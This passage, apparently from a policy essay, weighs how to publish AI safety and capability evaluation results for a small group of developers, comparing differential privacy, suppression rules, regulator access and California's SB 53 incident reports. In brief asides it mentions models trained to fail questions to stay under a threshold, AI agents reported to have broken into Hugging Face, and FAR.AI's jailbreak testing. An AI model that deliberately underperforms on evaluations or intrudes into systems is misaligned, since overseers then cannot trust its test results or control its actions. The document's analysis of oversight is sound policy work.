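Noise would then hide the little information that remained. With costs limited to between $0 and $14,000, the noise added to a plain mean of four costs at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of about $4,950. The lowest cost would be more informative than the mean, but one developer can change it by the full $14,000, so the standard deviation of its noise would be about $19,800.

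FAR.AI argues that the widely available model with the weakest safeguards largely determines everyone's safety, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try the next. Goel and colleagues similarly say that their own scores are not an assessment of risk, because a single successful attack may be enough to do harm, however many others fail. But the danger of a poorly guarded model also depends on how much help it can give, so one that knows little biology matters less than one that could guide an expert. All four models on the leaderboard are leading ones, so FAR.AI's argument is persuasive for them.

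The dollar figures are less solid than the ranking. They depend on FAR.AI's tools and assume an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI warns that the two strongest models may not withstand attacks it didn't try. But a gap of more than a hundredfold leaves room for a lot of error. Because the results include names, a hospital or ministry can choose a different supplier, and the developers at the bottom have a reason to catch up. FAR.AI thinks they can do so with defences that their competitors already use.

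### The objection that privacy protects the wrong developer

Together, these examples amount to a serious objection. Differential privacy keeps any participant from standing out, but the purpose of testing for dangerous capabilities is to find the model that does. A better algorithm can't remove this conflict, because the limit on detection follows from the definition of differential privacy.

Anomaly detection on private data involves the same conflict. *DPOAD* (2022) deals with organisations that hire an outside analyst to find unusual records, such as signs of an intrusion, and treats data released with ordinary differential privacy as unsuitable for the job. It proposes giving abnormal records less privacy so that the analysis of them is more accurate. The data owners first release noisy versions of their data, the analyst tells them which records look unusual, and the owners use this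 information to adjust the noise.

Defenders of differential privacy can fairly answer that the guarantee covers only what the aggregate reveals, so FAR.AI or anyone else can still test a released model and publish the result. That answer doesn't work for unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. For those, defenders have offered or could offer three ways to find the outlier while keeping the privacy.

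### Giving a regulator the exact results

The curator could publish noisy figures and send the exact scores, with names, to a regulator in confidence. Britain already has a similar arrangement, in which the AI Security Institute, a government body, holds the exact results.

The gain in accuracy is large. Suppose the limit is 0.70, the test has 280 questions, and the scores in the example reflect the models' true abilities. D's model, at 0.65, would exceed the limit by luck about 4 per cent of the time, while E's, at 0.80, would exceed it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A public alarm at ε = 1 with a similar rate of false alarms would flag E's model at most 14 per cent of the time.

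When the regulator acts on what it knows, it can reveal information about developers' scores that the noise in the published mean doesn't protect. If it blocks the release of E's model, everyone learns that E's score was too high. If it is known to block every model that scores above 0.70 and it blocks none, everyone learns that all five developers are within the limit. The regulator could reduce this leakage by first asking E in private to strengthen its safeguards. Outsiders would then see a late release, which could have many causes.

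The public also has to trust the regulator, which may lack the power to act or may be unwilling to act against a national champion. People who see only a noisy mean can't tell whether the regulator has overlooked a dangerous model. As long as testing is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can also decline to take part.

Still, this reply answers most of the objection where a competent regulator can compel testing and stop a release. When a model is dangerous, it matters most that someone able to intervene finds out in time, even if the public doesn't. Where no such regulator exists, sharing the exact score privately only lets one more organisation know it.

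### Withdrawing protection from dangerous models

Another approach is to protect only the developers that pass. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, developed the mathematics for a different setting, in which an agency searches records of people's contacts for terrorists or carriers of a disease. They point out that the agency can't identify its targets under ordinary differential privacy, because it promises everyone the same protection.

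They therefore divide the population into targeted and protected people and change the definition of neighbouring datasets. Two datasets now count as neighbours only if they contain the same targets and differ in one protected person's contacts. The search starts from a known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets it finds. When it has no more of these contacts to investigate, it ranks everyone else by how closely they are connected to the known targets, adds Laplace noise to the rankings and investigates from the top. In experiments on two large social networks, it found almost as many targets as a search without privacy protection.

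In the evaluation example, the evaluator could name any developer whose model scores above 0.70 and protect the rest. This would warn the public about E's model, but E would lose its protection. The evaluator could also publish a noisy mean for the other four, but because their scores could fall anywhere between 0 and 0.70, the mean would have 25 points of noise at ε = 1.

The guarantee doesn't cover who is on the list. Kearns and colleagues say they promise nothing about whether an observer can learn a person's status. If the evaluator names only E, readers know that A, B, C and D all scored 0.70 or less. This disclosure is limited, and it makes most of them look good.

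A harder problem is that in their model a person's status is fixed and separate from the contacts that the method protects, whereas in an evaluation the score decides the status. The method would protect the difference between 0.50 and 0.60 but not the difference between 0.69 and 0.71, so a developer near the threshold could lose all its privacy because of two or three questions. That developer would have a strong incentive to dispute the marking, or to train its model to fail just enough questions to stay below the threshold. The evaluator would have to fix the threshold before testing and retest any model close to it.

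The noisy search might be more useful for deciding which models to test thoroughly. Kearns and colleagues assume that checking someone's status is expensive, so the agency can do only a limited number of checks. An evaluator with money for two full laboratory studies could add noise to the results of a cheap screening test and study the two models that had the highest noisy scores. Outsiders who learned which models it had studied would learn little about the screening scores. But with only five developers, noise strong enough to give that protection would often lead the evaluator to study the wrong models.

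Other researchers define an anomaly by how a record compares with the rest of the data. In *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019) offer methods with proven accuracy for a common definition, in which a record is an anomaly if few other records lie close to it. They report very accurate results on a range of datasets.

That definition suits fraud better than dangerous capabilities. If an anomaly is a score with no other score within 0.10 of it, E is the only one among the five, since D is 0.15 away. If D had scored 0.72, E would no longer be an anomaly, even though two models would be over the limit instead of one. Calling E an anomaly also reveals that D's score is more than 0.10 away from E's. A fixed limit avoids both problems because whether a model exceeds it doesn't depend on the other models' scores.

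### Protecting capability scores but not safety scores

An evaluator could instead publish exact safety results under developers' names and add noise only to capability results. Developers would keep their commercial secrets, and customers would learn which models were safe.

The results that most worry regulators belong in both groups because they measure dangerous capabilities, such as planning a laboratory procedure or breaking into a network. If the evaluator treats such a score as a capability result, it hides the outlier again. If the evaluator treats it as a safety result, the developer loses the secret it hoped to keep, and rivals can use the score to estimate the model's other capabilities.

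Even tests that seem to measure only safety can reveal capability. Cisco (2026) cites reviews that found many safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability than with safety itself. This is weak evidence about any particular test, because Cisco is reporting other people's findings and is a vendor with its own safety leaderboard to promote. However, the AI Security Institute's comparison showed that tests of how well a model resists attacks reveal little about general capability.

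The case for publishing exact results is therefore strongest for safeguard tests on released models. Attackers could use a ranking to choose a target, but they can already try the models themselves. A hospital choosing a supplier can't easily run hundreds of thousands of test prompts. FAR.AI published its ranking but withheld some of its attacks. The case is weaker for an unreleased model, because no customer has to decide whether to use it yet and the developer still has time to fix it. An evaluator could give the exact safeguard result to the developer and the regulator before release, then publish it under the model's name when the model is released.

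## Other ways of publishing results from a small group

Statistical agencies have long had to publish totals for industries with only a few companies. Most protect those companies by withholding some figures and publishing the rest exactly.

### Withholding figures

SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for statistical agencies, describes the usual rules for deciding what to withhold. The simplest is a minimum count, normally three contributors, because in a group of two each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Under a dominance rule, the agency withholds a total if its largest contributors make up more than a set share of it. The guide gives an example in which this rule fails. An industry has a turnover of 100,000, and its two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. Neither exceeds a limit of 90 per cent, so the agency publishes the total. The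 second company can subtract its own 49,000 and learn that its rival's turnover is at most 51,000, only 2 per cent above the true figure.

The guide prefers the p% rule, which measures that error directly. If X is the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the second largest, the agency withholds the total when

X − x₂ − x₁ < (p/100) × x₁.

In the running example, D has the second-highest score. By subtracting its own score from the total, D can tell that E scored at most 3.10 − 0.65 = 2.45. This exceeds E's real score by 1.65, or 206 per cent (own arithmetic, like all the figures for invented data below), so the mean of 0.62 easily passes the rule. A stricter version of the rule accounts for rivals who pool their scores.

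| Rivals who pool their scores | Upper estimate of E's score | Error as a share of E's score |
|---|---|---|
| D alone | 2.45 | 206% |
| C and D | 1.85 | 131% |
| B, C and D | 1.30 | 63% |
| A, B, C and D | 0.80 | 0% |

The p% rule suits turnover and wages, which have no upper limit and vary enormously between companies, but it is a poor fit for benchmark scores. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the first three estimates in the table are useless. The rule also leaves out lower estimates. B, C and D can work out that A's and E's scores add up to 1.30, so E must have scored at least 0.30.

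To guard against all four rivals together, the evaluator would have to withhold the mean whatever value of p it chose. According to the guide, such coalitions are rather theoretical, but a financial adviser who worked for all the other companies could do the same calculation. A contractor that had tested A, B, C and D would be in the same position.

Raising the minimum count doesn't solve the problem. The guide gives the example of 100 companies, 99 of which are on the stock market and have to publish their figures, so anyone can work out the last company's figures. AI developers often publish their own benchmark scores. If all but one published their scores on the same test, an exact average would reveal the remaining developer's score, however large the group.

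Agencies also have to withhold extra figures so that readers can't recover the missing ones by subtraction. This is called secondary suppression, and it would leave very little of the five overlapping averages that exposed E earlier. A minimum count of three removes the averages for European and young developers, which cover two developers each. That leaves the averages for all five, for A, B and C, and for B, C and D, and any two of these still give something away:

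- The total for all five minus the total for A, B and C is 1.45, from which D can subtract its own 0.65 to find E's 0.80.
- The total for all five minus the total for B, C and D is 1.30, which lets A do the same.
- The two smaller groups together show that D scored 0.15 more than A, so each can work out the other's score.

The evaluator could therefore publish only one of its five averages. It would also have to check each new edition against the old ones. When F joined and the mean rose from 0.62 to 0.65, both means would have passed the p% rule, but the difference between them revealed F's score.

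To protect companies, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60 per cent of the roughly 3.6 million figures in its quarterly census of jobs and wages, according to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025). Even this protects them only against an attacker with no outside information. The census has 54 owners, mostly states, and each can publish its own figures. The paper warns that one state's release, combined with the bureau's, could undo the protection for another state.

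The agency also has to keep p secret, because readers who knew it could infer from each published total that the smaller contributions added up to at least that share of the largest one. The agency rules also don't account for what one figure implies about another, so they don't stop a rival from using one recovered score to predict the rest of a capability profile.

### Weaker protection for larger companies

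Ordinary differential privacy works badly for business data because one employer can be thousands of times larger than another. Disneyland Resort in California has about 36,000 employees. To hide whether the resort was included in a county's employment total at ε = 1, the curator would need to add Laplace noise with a scale of 36,000 jobs, which would make the total useless.

Per-record differential privacy gives each contributor its own ε, depending on how much that contributor affects the result. If the noise has a scale of 100 jobs, a café with five employees gets an ε of 0.05, a factory with 1,000 gets 10, and Disneyland, with 36,000, gets 360, which is practically no protection. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2024) presents methods developed for the US Census Bureau in which protection weakens much more slowly as size increases, so that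 even very large employers keep some.

Benchmark scores vary too little for this to help much. If the evaluator added Laplace noise with a scale of 1 to the total of the five scores, E's personal ε would be 0.80 and A's would be 0.50. The noise in the mean would still be 28 points, the same as under the ordinary guarantee at ε = 1.

It would make more difference to incident counts. A developer with ten incidents would get ten times the ε of a developer with one, so the developer with the worst record would have the least privacy. That could be useful, because the public most wants to know about that developer, but the developer might not agree to it. Webb and colleagues object that it is hard to defend a policy that guarantees strictly less privacy to some companies than to others.

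They propose a different guarantee, which protects only a company's details because its existence and approximate size are usually public. An attacker should find it hard to distinguish a company's true figure from others in an interval around it. With the settings they use, the interval is about 30 to 42 for an employer with 36 staff, and about 35,810 to 36,190 for one with 36,000. The interval grows with the size of the employer, but shrinks as a percentage of that size.

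Tests on employer data gave encouraging results for accuracy. In 2017 Haney and co-authors designed privacy definitions specifically for employer data, in what Webb and colleagues describe as one of the earliest formal approaches. When Haney's team tested the definitions on Census Bureau records at an ε of 1 or more, the errors were comparable to those of the existing methods and sometimes smaller, though they were larger for some complex tables.

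Webb and colleagues tested their approach on confidential data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for one state. Their better method underestimated the state's total employment by only 118 jobs, and in the industry breakdowns they plotted, estimates for all but the smallest groups were within 3 per cent of the true figures. The county estimates were less consistent. The median error was 11 jobs, but the mean was more than 4,000, so the estimate for at least one county was far off. The privacy guarantee was also fairly weak. An attacker who accepted a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could distinguish two values in the same interval up to 74 per cent of the time (own arithmetic). Webb and colleagues also found that ordinary differential privacy for whole establishments made the results fairly useless on artificial data.

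An evaluator could adapt this idea by promising to hide only differences of up to 0.05 in any developer's score. A difference of 0.05 moves the mean of five scores by 0.01, so at ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points instead of 28. If A, B, C and D colluded, their estimate of E's score would have an error of about 7 points. They would have trouble telling 0.80 from 0.75, but 0.80 and 0.30 are ten steps of 0.05 apart, which raises ε to 10 for that pair. If E scored 0.80, their estimate would correctly put E above a limit of 0.70 about 93 per cent of the time.

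This would give readers an accurate mean for a small group, which the ordinary guarantee can't do. It suits developers that want to hide their exact score from a rival but don't mind the rival knowing roughly where they stand. It gives almost no protection to a developer that wants to hide being far ahead. The error of 7 points would also do little to stop profile inference, because predictions from public scores are often off by nearly that much anyway.

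### The antitrust safe zone

In 1996 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said, in a policy since withdrawn, that they would not normally challenge rival health care providers for sharing data through surveys that met certain conditions. Mondaq's *FTC joins DOJ in withdrawing from long standing health care antitrust policy* lists these conditions. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five firms had to contribute. No firm could account for more than 25 per cent of any statistic, and readers had to be unable to identify any firm's data. The FTC described the same conditions in general guidance in 2014, according to an article in the National Law Review, and other industries came to rely on them.

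The five developers would narrowly fail this test, because E's 0.80 is 25.8 per cent of the total. If E had scored 0.76, they would have passed. A share of the total is a strange way to judge scores. Four developers at 0.70 and one at 0.90 would pass despite a 20-point lead, while four at 0.02 and one at 0.03 would fail even though the leader is only one point ahead.

The numerical limits don't stop collusion or comparisons between two surveys either. The condition that nobody can identify a firm's data would rule out both, but it is an aim with no method for achieving it. The authorities mainly wanted to stop companies from using shared data to coordinate prices or wages, whereas an evaluator wants to stop readers from learning a secret.

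The safe zone no longer exists. The Department of Justice withdrew its policy on 3 February 2023, and the FTC followed on 14 July, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *FTC Joins DOJ in Withdrawal of Healthcare Antitrust Guidelines* (2023). In *Federal Trade Commission Withdraws Healthcare Enforcement Policy Statements*, the FTC called the statements outdated and possibly too permissive about information sharing. It noted that companies had used the safe zone to share sensitive wage data in industries it was not meant to cover. The FTC now judges each case individually.

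In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They issued no replacement (Amato, *FTC and DOJ request public comments on the development of new competitor*, 2026). On 23 February 2026 they began asking for ideas for a new version, with a deadline of 24 April (Cadwalader, *In a once in a generation opportunity the FTC and DOJ seek*, 2026). Following the rule of five and 25 per cent therefore gives an evaluator no assured legal protection and, on its own, little privacy.

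### Grades, delay and released models

Broad grades hide more than rounding does. Suppose the evaluator divides the scale into quarters and reports only that the mean is between 0.50 and 0.75, so the five scores total between 2.50 and 3.75. If A, B, C and D pool their scores, they learn only that E scored at least 0.20. Readers also lose a lot of information, because the mean could rise by 12 points without changing the grade.

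However, this protection depends on luck. If the other four scores had added up to 3.05, the colluders could have learned from the grade of the mean whether E was above 0.70. A second average with different members, or a later edition, gives them another chance to learn about E's score. Grades contain no randomness, so the evaluator has no ε to add up over several releases.

Grading each developer separately reveals more. E would be the only one in the top quarter, and A's 0.50 would get the same grade as D's 0.65. If the evaluator publishes the grades with names, customers and regulators learn which model is the most capable, but not by how much. A rival can still use a grade to predict other scores, though less accurately than with an exact score. In the earlier two-factor example, the rival predicted 0.70 for laboratory planning from E's exact score. Using the midpoint of the top quarter,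 0.875, the rival would predict 0.76.

Delaying publication makes a recovered score less valuable. If the evaluator publishes the exact mean a year late, D and its allies can still recover E's score, but by then E may have replaced the model. Three months is probably too short a delay for AI. On the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, leading open models matched closed models that were four to seven months older, so a three-month-old score would often still reflect a lead that rivals wanted to close. A longer delay would protect the developer better, but it would also hold back warnings until they were no longer useful. Old safeguard results can also mislead, since safeguards can improve greatly within six months.

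Waiting until a model is released makes more sense than waiting for a fixed period, because outsiders can test a released model anyway. If E's model were still unreleased, the evaluator would publish a mean of 0.575 for the other four. Once E released it, the evaluator would publish a mean of 0.62 for all five. Readers could then work out E's score, but by then they could also test the model themselves.

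Until the developer released the model that scored 0.80, the published results would be too reassuring, because their highest score would be 0.65. The developer might use the model internally for months, and thieves might steal it. An evaluator that publishes only results for released models therefore needs someone else to see the results for unreleased ones.

### Tiered access and full naming

Under tiered access, a regulator gets the exact scores in confidence, while other developers might get grades and the public might get one average. This protects developers from the public and from one another, though the public still has to trust the regulator. Each extra recipient could leak the results, and anyone with access to two tiers can combine them.

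The public may wait a long time for results. California's ride-hailing regulator voted in August 2025 to release safety reports on Uber and Lyft but had not done so by the following June, as Rosenfeld (2026) reported in *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn't*. An average would have been a poor substitute because, with only two companies, each could work out the other's figure from its own.

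Full naming, as on FAR.AI's leaderboard, gives the results no privacy. Nobody needs to add noise or withhold figures, and readers can check the results against their own tests. The main drawback is that developers may refuse to take part where testing is voluntary.

Naming companies doesn't guarantee that they improve either. A group at Stanford University scores AI companies on how open they are about their models. The news site CalMatters reports that the average score fell in the year before California's new AI law took effect, and that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents. A company may lose fewer customers by being slow to disclose than by having weak safeguards.

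### California's incident reports

A California law, SB 53, will soon put the state government in the position of the evaluator. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Like aggregated benchmark results, the report will cover a small group of developers, though it will contain information about incidents rather than scores.

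Suppose five developers had zero, zero, zero, one and three incidents, for a total of four. The p% rule subtracts the two largest counts from the total, which leaves 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, so a statistical agency would withhold the total whatever value of p it used. If the total were published, the developer with one incident would know that its rivals had three between them, though not that a single rival had all three.

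Noise wouldn't help much. If the office counted at most three incidents per developer and protected each developer at ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of 4.2 incidents, more than the total. Protecting each incident instead of each developer would reduce that to 1.4, but the developer with three incidents would then have an ε of 3.

Linkage may be a bigger danger than subtraction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains that the incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model if either causes death or injury. Such incidents would probably be in the news already. Developers must tell the office the date of each incident, what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the office published even the month and type, readers could often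 match an entry to a press report.

The number of reported incidents may be very small at first. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A count of zero would expose nobody, but with a threshold that high, readers would learn little about safety from it.

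The number of reported incidents could grow if the state changes the law. In November 2026 the governor's office published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). More incidents would make each one harder to pick out, unless nearly all of them came from the same developer.

Totals published by other states could make the problem worse. New York and Illinois have also passed incident-reporting laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. If two states used the same definition and published totals for periods ending three months apart, comparing the totals could isolate a single incident, much as combining state and federal employment figures can expose a company.

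SB 53 already has tiered access. The office can pass full incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering risks such as the loss of trade secrets. The public can't obtain them through records requests. Developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally are restricted further, to staff who specifically need to see them. CalMatters reports that even the versions lawmakers receive may leave out what companies call trade secrets.

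The law forbids the yearly report from compromising trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But the section that requires the report sets no minimum count and no method for anonymising the information. The office's reporting page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, describes a confidential portal for submitting reports and doesn't mention a method either. No public guidance on this seems to have appeared by early December 2026, a few weeks before the requirement takes effect.

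Withholding nearly everything would defeat the purpose of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as a way of producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. With so few developers, an account of what went wrong and which precautions failed would probably be more useful than a table of counts. The office could leave out dates and model details and combine any similar incidents. It would still need to check each account against press reports, because a distinctive failure can identify a developer even without numbers.
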